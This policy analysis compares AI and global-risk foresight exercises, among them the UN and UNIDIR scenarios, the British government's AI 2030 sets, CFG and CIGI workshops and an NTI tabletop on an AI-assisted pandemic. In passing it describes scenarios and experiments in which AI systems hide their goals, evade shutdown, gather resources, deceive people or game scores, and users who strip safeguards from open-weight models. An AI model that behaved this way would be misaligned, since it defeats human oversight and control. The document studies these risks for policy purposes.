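UNIDIR used the scenarios in five workshops between April and June 2023, with more than 60 participants from the UN, governments, universities, civil society and companies, and then held 22 interviews. In the main report, also called *International Security in 2045*, Grand-Clément (2023) gives the results of a questionnaire that 34 participants completed before they saw the scenarios. They scored each projection on how closely it resembled the present, the future they expected and the future they wanted, and her team added up the scores by scenario.

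War and Peace matched the expected future best, at 70 per cent, but Waiting for Godot (66), Fragmented Fault Lines (65) and Paradise Lost (61) were close behind. A Modern Utopia matched the desired future at 95 per cent and the expected future at 23. Grand-Clément writes that War and Peace was also closest to the present, although Fragmented Fault Lines is one point higher in her figures. These percentages measure resemblance, and those for the expected future add up to 285, so they cannot serve as forecasts. The sample was also unbalanced, with 62 per cent of answers from UN staff and none from an African government.

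The participants expected the five worlds to change over time. They saw Waiting for Godot as a phase that could decay into Paradise Lost, and expected War and Peace to get worse before it improved. Even A Modern Utopia seemed unstable to them, because people who had forgotten past horrors might stop working to prevent new ones.

Grand-Clément drew 18 threats from these discussions. Two concern technology directly: the difficulty of regulating it without blocking innovation, and unequal access to it. Her suggestions, which she calls ideas for discussion rather than recommendations, include more flexible rules, and better export controls alongside better ways to share technology. Participants complained that narrow mandates keep UN agencies from working on linked problems, and that small delegations cannot keep up with a crowded disarmament calendar. Pauwels had made much the same complaint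 about the separation of fields in 2019, but this time it came largely from people who work in them.

### What respondents expected from AI, disease and cyberattacks

The Secretary-General's office began with a much larger group, the respondents to a survey for the United Nations Global Risk Report. The UN surveyed governments, companies, civil society, risk experts and its own staff between February and May 2024 and released the results in July 2025, according to IISD. It received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, dropping most of the others because they were too incomplete. Europe and Northern America supplied 46 per cent of the responses it kept.

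Respondents rated 28 risks for likelihood and severity, and the UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how well international institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate each risk, and chose the period in which they expected it to significantly harm a large part of humanity.

| Risk | Importance, rank out of 28 | Preparedness, 1 to 7 | Chose 2025–2031 |
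|---|---|---|---|
| AI and frontier technologies | 17th | 4.1 | 42% |
| New pandemic | 12th | 4.2 | 41% |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 14th | 3.9 | 38% |
| Biorisks | 11th | 4.3 | 34% at most |

The UN published only the five highest shares for each period. Biorisks were not in the top five for 2025–2031, and the lowest share listed was 34 per cent, so their share was at most 34 per cent. The biorisks category covers natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks and overlaps heavily with a new pandemic.

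The 42 per cent for AI is the share of respondents who picked those years, not a probability, and it leaves out anyone who thought the harm had already begun. The UN's timeline of risks can also mislead, because it shows a new pandemic under 2032–2039, where it was the top risk with 27 per cent, even though more respondents placed a pandemic in 2025–2031.

AI ranked first among the risks people expected soon but only 17th in importance. One reason may be that the UN defined the AI risk very broadly, to include bias, inequality and misinformation, so respondents thinking of biased software would have rated it less severe than those thinking of weapons. Another may be geography, since AI or cybersecurity reached the top ten in North Africa and parts of Asia but not in Europe and North America, where almost half the respondents lived.

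The survey came closest to addressing convergence when it asked how risks are connected. Each respondent received five of the 28 risks at random, so about 200 people considered each one. For each risk, they named one other that would cause it, one that would make it worse and one that would follow from it. Geopolitical tensions had the strongest connections, with a score of 155, followed by inaction on climate change (143) and biorisks (125). Cybersecurity breakdown was also in the top ten, at 77, but AI was not.

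Respondents may still have seen a link between AI and biology, because each could name only one aggravating risk. If all 200 had considered AI the second most important aggravator of biorisks, the link would have scored zero. The survey favored the most obvious connections, which tended to lie within one category, so it was bad at finding less obvious ones between technologies.

The data are also becoming dated. The World Economic Forum's *Overview of methodology* (2026) describes a comparable survey of more than 1,300 experts, conducted in August and September 2025. The UN has promised a second report by December 2026, which should show whether opinion about AI has shifted.

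### Four archetypes and four shocks

The United Nations' *Foresight Scenario Building Methodology* describes how the UN Futures Lab built the scenarios. The Lab took the ten risks with the strongest connections and applied the archetype method, which starts from a few general patterns of change and fits the details to them. Jim Dator, the futures researcher behind the method, used continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. The UN's four patterns are instead ordered by how much governments, companies and civil society cooperate, from least to most.

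For each pattern, the Lab then traced how one risk sets off others and added a disruptive event. It also turned each story into settings for International Futures, a computer model from the University of Denver that covers 188 countries, and asked experts to review the results. The report contains shortened versions of the stories, without the modelling results.

| Archetype | Cooperation | Event | What follows |
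|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Fragmented and collapsing | Ice shelves collapse and seas rise | Flooded cities, famine, chaotic migration |
| Status Quo | Unchanged and uncoordinated | A fake video campaign shows a country preparing for war on an ally | Distrust, separated networks, more cyberattacks |
| Progress | Improved | A new pandemic | Governments limit the disease, though rich countries benefit most |
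| Breakthrough | Strong and accelerating | A worldwide cybersecurity breakdown | Recovery within hours, then wider cooperation |

The UN took the events from a separate list of 11 risks that respondents considered both important and poorly prepared for. Disinformation and cybersecurity breakdown are also among the ten risks, but natural hazards and a new pandemic are not.

The four scenarios mostly present AI combined with other technologies as a benefit. In Breakdown, countries that combine AI with satellite data can protect their own people, and they use the advantage to gain power over others. The Progress scenario includes advanced diagnostics, better data sharing and some reduction in biorisks through cooperation. In Breakthrough, health authorities detect threats faster because countries trust one another with data. Nobody uses AI to cause a biological or cyber disaster in any of the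 scenarios, which is surprising because the survey had ranked AI first among the risks of the next few years.

### Cooperation or an easier shock?

The UN presents the "stark differences" between the four futures as a choice about cooperation. However, each future pairs a different level of cooperation with a different event, so the scenarios cover only four of the 16 possible combinations.

Suppose a reader scores the damage in the four stories, from Breakdown to Breakthrough, as 9, 7, 3 and 1. The differences could come entirely from cooperation, with equally severe events in every story, or entirely from the severity of the events, with cooperation having no effect. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, as does any mixture of them.

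Swapping the events gives a rough test of how much cooperation matters. If the ice shelves collapsed in Breakthrough, governments could pay for sea defences and organise relocation, but the water would still rise. A cybersecurity breakdown in Breakdown would last longer because countries would withhold information from one another, but it might still end within days or weeks, since companies have their own reasons to repair their systems. Cooperation therefore probably matters, but the UN gave the least cooperative world an irreversible disaster and the most cooperative world one that engineers can fix. This makes the gap between the best and worst futures look wider than cooperation alone would make it.

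In fairness to the UN, cooperation can also affect which disasters happen. The ice shelves collapse in Breakdown partly because governments have abandoned their climate commitments, so that damage can be attributed to a failure of cooperation. The same argument does not work for the cybersecurity breakdown, which happens suddenly in a world that has done nearly everything right.

Survey respondents had named joint action by governments as the most effective response, and the Lab built that answer into the scenarios. The scenarios therefore do not independently support the survey either.

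The UN could have avoided the problem and still written only four scenarios by describing two events, such as a pandemic and a cybersecurity breakdown, each with weak and with strong cooperation. Readers could then compare the two versions of each event and see whether cooperation helps more against disease than against a network failure. The result would still reflect the writers' judgement, but readers could tell which judgement it reflected.

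A workshop exercise from outside the UN does separate its two factors. It is described in *The Geopolitical Lens*, a report on meetings held in Geneva and New York in 2023 by GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy. Participants combined peace or war with technology that either concentrates power in a few hands or spreads it among many, which gave four futures. In the violent future with concentrated power, a few states or companies weaponise technology and watch their populations closely. In the one where power is spread out, crime syndicates, terrorists and citizen hackers become involved. The comparison is useful for studying convergence because it separates the greater harm strong actors could do from the wider access weak ones could gain.

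GESDA's grid has a different weakness, which is that the participants made peace or war an axis, although it is the outcome a government would like to influence. The grid therefore describes a future of war with widely distributed technology without explaining what led to it. GESDA's text partly fills this gap. In it, GESDA suggests that moving from that future to a peaceful one would probably take capable institutions and regulation that can adapt quickly, though neither is an axis of the grid.

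## The British government's AI scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) set its scenarios in 2030 and wrote them for British officials who have policies to test. UNIDIR and the UN Secretary-General's office both looked more than 20 years ahead, and neither wrote for one particular user. GO-Science has produced two sets, in 2023 and 2026, so readers can see which assumptions it had to change after less than three years.

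### From 32 combinations to five

GO-Science prepared the first set of scenarios quickly, for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) dates from January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government departments took part in workshops or reviewed drafts. The scenarios draw on the same evidence as a companion paper on the risks of the most advanced AI, which GO-Science researched between April and September 2023.

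The team identified 27 uncertainties through workshops and background research, then grouped them into five critical ones: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well states cooperate. The team then described two extreme outcomes for each. For capability, the extremes were systems that only answer requests under human supervision and an early form of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks), which could improve itself and set its own goals.

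Five factors with two outcomes each give 32 (2⁵) combinations. The team narrowed these down by morphological analysis, which compares outcomes from different factors two at a time. Five such factors require 40 comparisons.

These tests removed 19 futures that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. The experts then voted to help choose the final five, looking for variety and interest. The other eight were dropped because the experts found them less useful, so officials can't assume that a future is impossible because it isn't among the five.

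The five scenarios are also not the most coherent of the 32. The experts thought that very capable AI fitted best with control by a few large companies, yet the set included "Unpredictable Advanced AI", in which highly capable models are open to everyone. Including a less coherent scenario is reasonable in an exercise meant to stretch officials' thinking.

A more serious problem is that the futures with more open access to AI are also the less safe ones, so readers can't tell whether openness causes the danger. GO-Science scored each future from 1 to 5. The two with the most open access scored 1 and 2 for safety, while the three with the most restricted access scored 4, 4 and 5. The UN's four scenarios had a similar problem, because readers couldn't separate the effect of cooperation from the choice of disaster. GO-Science also listed stronger international collaboration among three measures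 that it thought officials would be unlikely to regret, but none of the five futures scored above 3 for cooperation between states, so officials couldn't see that measure working in any of them.

The team deliberately left out largely favourable futures. This may have affected how members of the public responded when Thinks, a research company, showed them the scenarios. Participants put safety above capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits.

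### What changed by 2026

For the June 2026 update, GO-Science worked with the science ministry and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. Officials from 13 departments and agencies joined the workshops, and 16 outside specialists advised or reviewed. The team rewrote all the evidence but largely kept the critical uncertainties. After comments from reviewers, it separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI, bringing the number of uncertainties to six. It also moved limits such as shortages of chips and data from the access uncertainty to the capability uncertainty, and renamed "safety" to "security".

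The Government Office for Science now defines each uncertainty as a scale from 1 to 5. Six scales with five values give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Comparing the uncertainties in pairs requires only 375 judgements, because there are 15 pairs with 25 combinations each. The Office does not report how many combinations remained, and it mentions no new vote. Four of the five futures were developed from the first set, so the 2023 vote still influences what officials read.

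The table gives the scores for 2026, with those of the closest 2023 scenario in brackets. The comparison is rough because the scales differ slightly.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (AI Disappoints) | 1 (1) | 3 (1) | 4 (4) | 1 (2) | 1 | 3 (3) |
| Open Frontier (AI Wild West) | 1 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) | 3 (3) | 3 | 2 (2) |
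| Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | 3 (4) | 1 (1) | 4 (5) | 5 (3) | 4 | 1 (1) |
| Take-Off (Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge) | 5 (5) | 2 (1) | 1 (4) | 4 (5) | 5 | 1 (2) |

A low score does not mean that little happens. At 1 for capability, AI in 2030 is still much better than it was in 2026, and at 5 for security there is still some malicious use. The Office renamed "AI Disappoints" because it no longer thought outright disappointment likely, since companies could find new uses for existing models even if progress slowed. (It is not quite consistent about Slow Burn, whose access score is 3 in the narrative and 2 in the annex that lists the changes.)

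By 2026, well before 2030, AI had already passed the low end of the 2023 capability scale, which described systems that only answered requests. The Office was by then writing about agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little human help. It cited measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI autonomy, in which leading models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time.

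The Office added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It also merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into Take-Off, which lowered Take-Off's security score from 4 to 1. This partly fixes the fault in the first set, because Take-Off is dangerous even though few people can use its best models.

The update also has two pairs of scenarios, with AI equally capable within each pair. One pair, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, describes AI's capabilities in almost the same words, but attackers mostly fail to get ahead in Slow Burn and succeed in Open Frontier. Slower progress alone may therefore not solve the security problem, although the two scenarios also differ in access, adoption and cooperation.

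### One score for two kinds of danger

The Security uncertainty consists of alignment (whether a system pursues what its operators intend), control (whether people can monitor and stop it), interpretability (whether people can understand how it reaches its results), and malicious use.

The first three concern systems that fail their operators, whereas malicious use often depends on a system that reliably follows instructions. In Transformation Economy, most systems behave as intended, yet serious misuse continues, and the score is 4. In Take-Off, the leading systems resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, but the most advanced one has hidden goals, and the score is 1. Checks on customers would help against misuse but do almost nothing about hidden goals, so a policy team should probably split the score into separate ratings for the two problems before using it.

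The evidence for the two dangers also differs. For malicious use, the Office cites real cases, including a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to a 2025 report by Anthropic. For loss of control, it relies mainly on experiments in which models deceived people or altered their surroundings to get a better score, and on theoretical arguments that an agent would seek power whatever its final goal. It adds that nobody knows how to make models reliably follow their operators' intentions, and that spending on capabilities may be more than 100 times spending on alignment research. It concludes that AI will probably reach human level in risky fields such as cyber offence before anyone has a dependable solution.

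Under Capability, the Office includes "technology convergence", which asks what quantum computing, engineering biology, neuroscience, telecommunications and networked devices could do for AI. For example, neuroscience might suggest better model designs, and quantum computing might speed up the search for drugs and materials. Security covers how AI could help someone misuse biology, and Access covers whether that person can obtain the model. No single score covers the combination, so a team concerned with AI and biology has to combine three parts of the annex itself.

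### Attacks, rogue systems and new medicines

Much of the difference between the five futures comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Office estimates that these models currently take about three months to match closed ones. In Transformation Economy the delay has grown to around 18 months, and in Open Frontier the performance gap has narrowed greatly.

| Scenario | Cyberattacks | Dual-use science | Control of AI systems | Science and health |
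|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Common, but defences mostly keep pace | Not discussed separately | Agents sometimes delete files or obey an attacker | Some help with drug discovery; public opposition deters some use in healthcare |
| Open Frontier | Attackers outpace defenders and disrupt infrastructure | Open-weight models could help people cause serious harm | Rogue systems occasionally gather resources and evade shutdown | Some help with drug discovery; cultural expectations limit use in healthcare |
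| Augmented Growth | Defensive AI prevents most large-scale harm | Not discussed separately | Systems mostly act as intended | Major advances in biotechnology; better diagnosis and personal care plans |
| Transformation Economy | Misuse persists, and AI in payment systems makes attacks more damaging | Not discussed separately | Systems mostly act as intended, but people overrule them less and less | Similar advances, with large improvements in health |
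| Take-Off | A small lead could leave a rival state defenceless | Severe harm is possible even from unskilled users | The leading system conceals its goals and controls critical systems | Decades of discovery within a few years |

Open Frontier describes most clearly how wider access leads to harm. Businesses choose open-weight models because they are cheaper and need less computing power. Other users retrain the models to remove the safeguards, and authorities struggle to monitor what happens on private computers. States and criminal groups then run automated cyber campaigns that last for weeks. But openness also lets outside researchers examine the models, makes them affordable for small companies, and leaves countries other than the United States and China less dependent on American suppliers.

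The scenarios cover biology in much less detail than cyberattacks. The Office mentions harmful uses of AI's scientific abilities in only two of the five futures, and says only that they "could" have serious results. Nobody uses AI to cause an outbreak in any of the five, or in the UN's scenarios. Health officials therefore have less to work with than cybersecurity officials, who get attackers, targets and effects. The Office may have been wise to leave detail out of a public document, but it could have described an unexplained outbreak and the strain on hospitals without saying how anyone caused the outbreak.

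The scenarios' benefits are not proportional to their risks. Take-Off has the most dramatic scientific advances, including hundreds of new drugs, but clinical trials still limit how fast these reach patients. Healthcare is already much better in Augmented Growth, where AI is under better control than in any other scenario. In Slow Burn, AI is fairly secure but goes unused in places where it could have helped patients.

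### A stress test with invented scores

The Office tells officials to stress-test a policy by asking, in each of the five scenarios, what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or adapt now. It does not ask them to score anything, but the example below uses invented scores to make the next step easier to see.

In this hypothetical example, a government can afford one new measure against people who use AI to cause biological harm. The first option is managed access, in which developers give their most capable models only to users they have checked. The second is synthesis screening, assuming that suppliers carry out the checks even if the law does not require them to. The third is better disease surveillance. Each option gets a score from 0 (useless) to 10 (fully effective) in each scenario.

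| Measure | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | 6 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 5.8 | 4 |
| Synthesis screening | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 3 |
| Disease surveillance | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5.4 | 4 |

The scores follow from the scenarios. Managed access works well when a few companies hold the best models, but it fails in Open Frontier, where anyone can download a model nearly as good. It also does little about a model with its own goals. Screening is useful in every scenario because a person with a dangerous design still has to obtain the material. Surveillance adds little in Slow Burn, where this threat is small, but in Take-Off it can detect an outbreak whatever its cause.

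A measure's regret in a given future is the best score that any available measure gets there minus the measure's own score. In Take-Off the best score is 7, so managed access, which scores 3, has a regret of 4. Across the five futures, the regrets are 0, 3, 0, 0 and 4 for managed access; 1, 0, 3, 2 and 2 for screening; and 4, 0, 3, 2 and 0 for surveillance. A cautious government chooses the measure whose largest regret is smallest.

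Managed access has the best average, but screening has the smallest maximum regret, which makes it the robust policy here. Screening comes first only in the Open Frontier scenario, though, where it ties with surveillance.

The average depends on how the five futures are weighted, even though it looks like the more natural guide. An average of 5.8 treats all five as equally likely. If Take-Off instead gets a weight of 40 per cent and the other four get 15 per cent each, managed access falls to 5.1, screening falls to 5.45 and surveillance rises to 5.8, which reverses their order. The Office declines to say how likely the futures are, so nobody can say which average is right.

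Maximum regret needs no such weights, but it gives a future that almost nobody expects as much influence as one that seems nearly certain. The result also depends on which options are compared. If the government drops surveillance from the comparison, the best score in Take-Off falls to 5 and the largest regret of managed access falls to 3, the same as that of screening. The ranking of these two options therefore depends on whether the comparison includes surveillance, which the government was not going to choose. The method also treats a point as equal in every future, although losing one in Take-Off might lead to many more deaths than losing one in Slow Burn.

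Governments can often afford more than one measure. If two measures together do at least as well as the better of them in each future, managed access and surveillance score at least 6, 6, 9, 8 and 7. These match the best score of any single measure in each future, so the pair has no regret compared with the single measures. Screening is the safest choice on its own but is not in the best pair, because managed access and surveillance are strong in different futures.

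The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios. It assumed high AI capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether its versions were credible and complete. Narrowing the set saved effort and focused the work on the futures that would put the most pressure on the health system. But it also excluded Open Frontier, which is one of only two futures that mention dual-use science and the one in which cyberattacks disrupt critical infrastructure. The choice of futures can matter as much as the scores. In the invented example, leaving out the first two futures lowers the largest regret of surveillance to 3, level with screening.

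### Leaving out British policy

In both sets of scenarios, the British government introduces no new policies before 2030, an assumption GO-Science calls "policy off". The main reason is to avoid counting a policy's effects twice. If a scenario already included a British law on access to AI models, an official testing such a law against it would find that it added very little. The assumption also lets departments use the same scenarios without first agreeing on what the government will do.

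Another argument for leaving out British policy is that Britain is only one country. GO-Science warned against overstating any single government's influence, and this omission probably changes a global scenario much less than leaving out American policy would.

The objection to leaving government intervention out of the scenarios is that GO-Science itself does not expect the futures that result. It wrote in the first set that it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Every scenario is therefore somewhat worse than it should be, at least for harms that Britain can influence. GO-Science warns in the update that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm, but the warning is explicitly about a world without government intervention. Readers who miss this condition will mistake it for a forecast.

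The rule is also uneven, since other governments act throughout. In Take-Off, the United States partners with its leading AI companies and decides who can use their models. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, agree on shared safety standards. Britain could hardly join such an agreement without adopting a policy. An official who tests British support for international standards against Augmented Growth, the most favourable scenario, would therefore count the effect of that support twice. The same may apply to the invented 9 for managed access.

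The Office could keep most of the advantages by writing Augmented Growth in two versions, one with the agreement and one without. Officials would then see how much of the good outcome depends on the agreement.

### Leaving out likelihoods

The Office also treats the likelihood of each future as out of scope. One practical reason is that if it called one future the most likely, busy officials would prepare for that one and ignore the others, reducing the exercise to a single forecast. The Office also sees the future of AI as subject to deep uncertainty.

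Assigning probabilities to the scenarios also makes little logical sense, because probabilities add up to 100 per cent only when exactly one of the outcomes must happen. The Office says the real future will mix elements of several scenarios and may pass from one into another, so "a 20 per cent chance of Open Frontier" has no clear meaning. Taken literally, each scenario is also only one of 15,625 possible combinations of six scores, and the chance of getting all six exactly right is tiny.

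On the other hand, officials have to divide money between measures, so they will weigh the futures even if nobody gives them probabilities. When the health department treated advanced AI as a certainty, for example, it gave zero weight to two of the five futures. A published estimate would at least have let others challenge that choice.

The Office does make some judgements of likelihood. It states that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI. In 2023 it classed superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at every task, as a "wildcard" that was possible but not likely by 2030. These judgements would be more useful with numbers. The Office could have left probabilities out of its five stories but given rough odds for its three paths of capability, in which progress slows, continues or accelerates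 sharply, because those paths are mutually exclusive and cover nearly every possibility. How much to trust such numbers is part of a wider dispute about methods.

### A European set and a Canadian workshop

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios in July 2025. It had chosen morphological analysis before the first British set came out and saw that set as further support for the choice. CFG began with 25 factors and cut them to nine, mainly by removing those that were causes or effects of others. It then phrased each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 (2⁹) combinations. The team judged groups of three as well as pairs, which avoids a weakness of UNIDIR's method, and grouped the surviving combinations into about ten types. The five core futures in CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and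 in how concentrated AI development is.

CFG's nine questions are more precise than the British scales. CFG separates misuse from alignment, and asks whether safeguards on leading closed models and on biological design tools are good enough to prevent very large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills more than a million people. It also asks about policy, specifically whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict the most dangerous models.

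However, CFG removed some plausible futures that seemed less relevant. It left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse, to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers. (Its notation for the excluded pair describes the opposite case, probably by mistake.) The exclusion makes sense for a team preparing governments for trouble, but it means the scenarios are not evidence that open-weight models lead to misuse. CFG also values these models for spreading innovation and preventing concentrated power, and recommends pairing them with stronger defences.

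CFG points out in *Business as usual AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, while the technology changes within months. This strengthens the case for the EU to prepare measures in advance.

The Canadian exercise was much smaller. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a research institute, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the Canadian prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 people to Ottawa for one day. They included intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, combines five rates of progress with two levels of human control and three patterns of competition, giving 30 futures. CIGI picked five, favouring extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them.

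Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence. In one, two or more rivals control it, in another a single power does, and in the third nobody does. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence developed soon, but they included two scenarios in which people do because some companies and policymakers are aiming for them. They recommend preparing for superintelligence, and argue that even a 5 per cent chance of it within five years would justify doing so. The argument is sound if the possible harm is large enough. But participants who spend a day on futures chosen for being extreme will probably come away worried, so their concern is weak evidence that such futures are likely.

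The two milder Canadian futures are more relevant to dual-use technology. In "Precarious Precipice", many states and companies have advanced AI. This AI could help hostile groups with cyber, chemical or biological attacks, and it might let one state find the hidden nuclear weapons that another relies on to retaliate. The British scenarios do not discuss this nuclear danger.

In "AI Stall", AI in 2030 is barely better than in 2026. Misuse still causes serious economic and physical harm, because attackers adopt AI faster than the people who defend computer networks or guard against biological terrorism. In "Slow Burn", AI improves substantially before progress slows, but defenders mostly keep up. Better AI therefore does not always favour attackers, and much depends on how quickly defenders adopt new tools. A government can gather some evidence of that speed now, for example by measuring how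 long hospitals and laboratories take to fix a known weakness in their computer systems.

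## The 2025 Munich exercise on an AI-assisted pandemic

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, built a tabletop exercise around an attack in which someone uses AI to cause an outbreak, which nobody does in the UN and British scenarios. NTI scheduled it for 13 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security whose organisers were partners in the exercise. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O’Prey et al., 2025), which NTI published in December, describes the plot, the discussion and the epidemic model behind the figures.

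The 14 participants had backgrounds in AI, biotechnology, public health and security. They included a professor from Harvard, the deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the head of the German armed forces' microbiology institute. Two worked for Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, and one had been president of NTI. Nobody came from the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

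### Three moves in Ankovia

The first move opens on 15 July 2026 in Ankovia, a fictional country. Doctors find an unusual enterovirus in several cities at once, and scientists see signs of genetic engineering. The virus has already reached 12 other countries, and no vaccine or treatment works against it.

Four weeks later, the World Health Organization (WHO) declares a pandemic emergency. Investigators trace the attack to KILL-9, a well-funded extremist group with apocalyptic aims, whose members include trained microbiologists and virologists. The group had posed as a synthetic biology start-up to buy what it needed, and evidence from its rural compound confirms that it used biological design tools. Its members expected to survive the pandemic at the compound on their own supplies.

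The last move is set a year later, as vaccine distribution begins. The participants now serve on an international commission of inquiry. They judge several ways to prevent a similar pandemic by how effective and feasible each would be and how much it would hold back useful science, then recommend whether to adopt, reject or further explore each one. The exercise therefore produced opinions about prevention policy more than evidence of how leaders behave in a crisis.

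| Date | Cases | Deaths | Deaths per 100 cases | Average doubling time of cases since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | 1.5 | |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | 2.7 | 10 days |
| 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | 7.0 | 33 days |

The doubling times in the last column are calculated from the case figures. If cases grow by a factor *r* in *t* days, the average doubling time is *t* × ln 2 / ln *r*. Between the first two dates, cases grow by a factor of 6.64 in 28 days, so the doubling time is 28 × 0.693 / 1.893, or a little over ten days. Between the second and third, they grow by a factor of about 2,360 in 367 days, so the doubling time is about 33 days.

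If the spread had not slowed and cases had kept doubling about every ten days, everyone in the world would have been infected by early January 2027, seven months before the exercise's last move.

### What the epidemic model adds

Two analysts at the consulting firm Deloitte developed the model. It divides the population of each of the six WHO regions into groups, such as susceptible, infectious, ventilated and recovered, and calculates how many people move between groups each day. At first each infected person infects 2.4 others on average, a figure the modellers took from outbreaks of a natural relative of the virus. After 30 days, masks and social distancing cut this by 40 per cent, to 1.44. The epidemic still grows, because each case leads to more than one other, but much more slowly.

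The model's assumptions about ventilators also help explain why the share of patients who die rises from 1.5 to 7 per cent, though part of the rise is due to delay, since people die some time after they become cases. One infected person in ten needs a ventilator to survive. Nine in ten of these patients seek treatment, and 95 per cent of those who get a ventilator live. About 1.5 per cent of all infected people would therefore die if there were enough ventilators, and 10 per cent if there were none.

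The six regions have about 658,000 ventilators between them, and each patient needs one for 28 days, so hospitals can take roughly 23,500 new patients a day. By the last move, about 86 million people have needed a ventilator or soon will. Spread over the year since the second move, that is around 230,000 a day, ten times what hospitals can handle. Ventilators are also very unevenly distributed, with 21.5 per 100,000 people in the Americas and 2.4 in the WHO's South-East Asian region.

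These results are useful to a health ministry, which can vary an assumption and see how the outcome changes. However, the total of 60,206,021 deaths is far less exact than it looks, because it depends heavily on numbers that the organisers chose for the story, such as the one-in-ten rate of severe illness. Halving that rate would cut deaths by roughly half or more, since the available ventilators would also cover a larger share of severe cases.

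The model can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is, because it starts after infected people have appeared in countries around the world. It helps estimate the damage from an attack (*H* in the earlier formula for expected harm), but not *N* or *p*. The curve would be the same if the virus had escaped by accident.

### AI on the side of the defenders

AI also speeds up work on the vaccine in the second move. Severance and colleagues write that AI could eventually cut the development of vaccines and treatments from months to days or weeks. Little of this gain appears in the scenario, where distribution begins a year after the WHO's declaration. A vaccine still has to be tested and manufactured after it is designed.

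At the scenario's average doubling time of 33 days, a vaccine ready 100 days earlier would have arrived when there were about 100 million cases instead of 857 million. This estimate is rough because growth probably varied over the year. Once the vaccine was ready, supply would become the main difficulty. In the model, the world gives 4 million single doses a day, and at that rate it would take more than five years to reach everyone. In this scenario, a government might save more lives by paying for spare factories than for faster vaccine design.

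The scenario includes no stated role for AI in detecting the outbreak, but participants thought it could help by spotting patterns in health data, genetic sequences and wastewater samples. With cases doubling every ten days, an alarm 20 days earlier would have come at about 14,000 cases instead of nearly 55,000, though it would have helped only if governments acted on it.

One participant argued that AI may help terrorist groups most in carrying out attacks, because they lack expertise, while states, which can already hire experts, may gain more in surveillance, vaccines and outbreak modelling. If so, the number of possible attackers and the quality of the defence could both rise, and the overall effect on risk would depend on which rose faster.

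### Six findings and the disagreements behind them

Severance and colleagues drew six findings from the discussion:

1. The fictional pandemic is plausible, and governments should act soon to prevent one like it.
2. AI is lowering the barriers to biological weapons and raising the worst harm they could do.
3. Existing security arrangements are not ready for this threat, but there are many points at which somebody could intervene.
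4. The people who develop biological AI models can take the lead in making them safer.
5. The world needs an official international forum to assess and address these risks.
6. Safeguards must take account of the benefits of AI in biology and avoid holding back science unduly.

No participant wanted to wait and see, but they disagreed about how far the barriers to an attack have fallen. Some imagined a near future in which a person describes a goal to a language model, which then directs design tools and robotic laboratories with little human involvement. Others replied that an attacker would still have to obtain materials and equipment and have practical skills that people mostly learn in the laboratory. These views are compatible if the first describes a few years from now and the second describes today.

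The KILL-9 scenario can't settle the disagreement, because the group had its own virologists. It depicts AI increasing the harm done by people who were already capable. The claim that AI gives newcomers access to such weapons needs other evidence, such as trials that measure how much AI helps them.

The participants also disagreed about how much AI would help states with biological weapons. One thought that governments rarely lack the expertise and so have less need of AI. Others thought AI would make a state's weapons more effective, and saw no feasible way to stop a government from using AI for this except by influencing its intentions.

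The fourth finding deserves some caution. The participants reasoned that developers understand their own models better than regulators do, which is probably true, and pointed to the makers of synthetic DNA, who set up voluntary screening standards. But two of the 14 worked for such a maker, and no one from the leading AI companies was there to say what they would accept. The participants also doubted whether voluntary norms could keep up with the technology, and saw a conflict with the academic tradition of sharing tools openly.

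### Where somebody could have stopped KILL-9

Before anyone falls ill in an attack like this, the group has to form a plan, set up its false company, gain access to design tools, obtain synthetic DNA and equipment, do the laboratory work, and release the result. The participants thought the step from a digital design to physical material was crucial, because the attackers must then deal with suppliers. They also suggested watching for suspicious patterns in purchases, payments and communications. One recommended learning from how financial regulators trace cryptocurrency.

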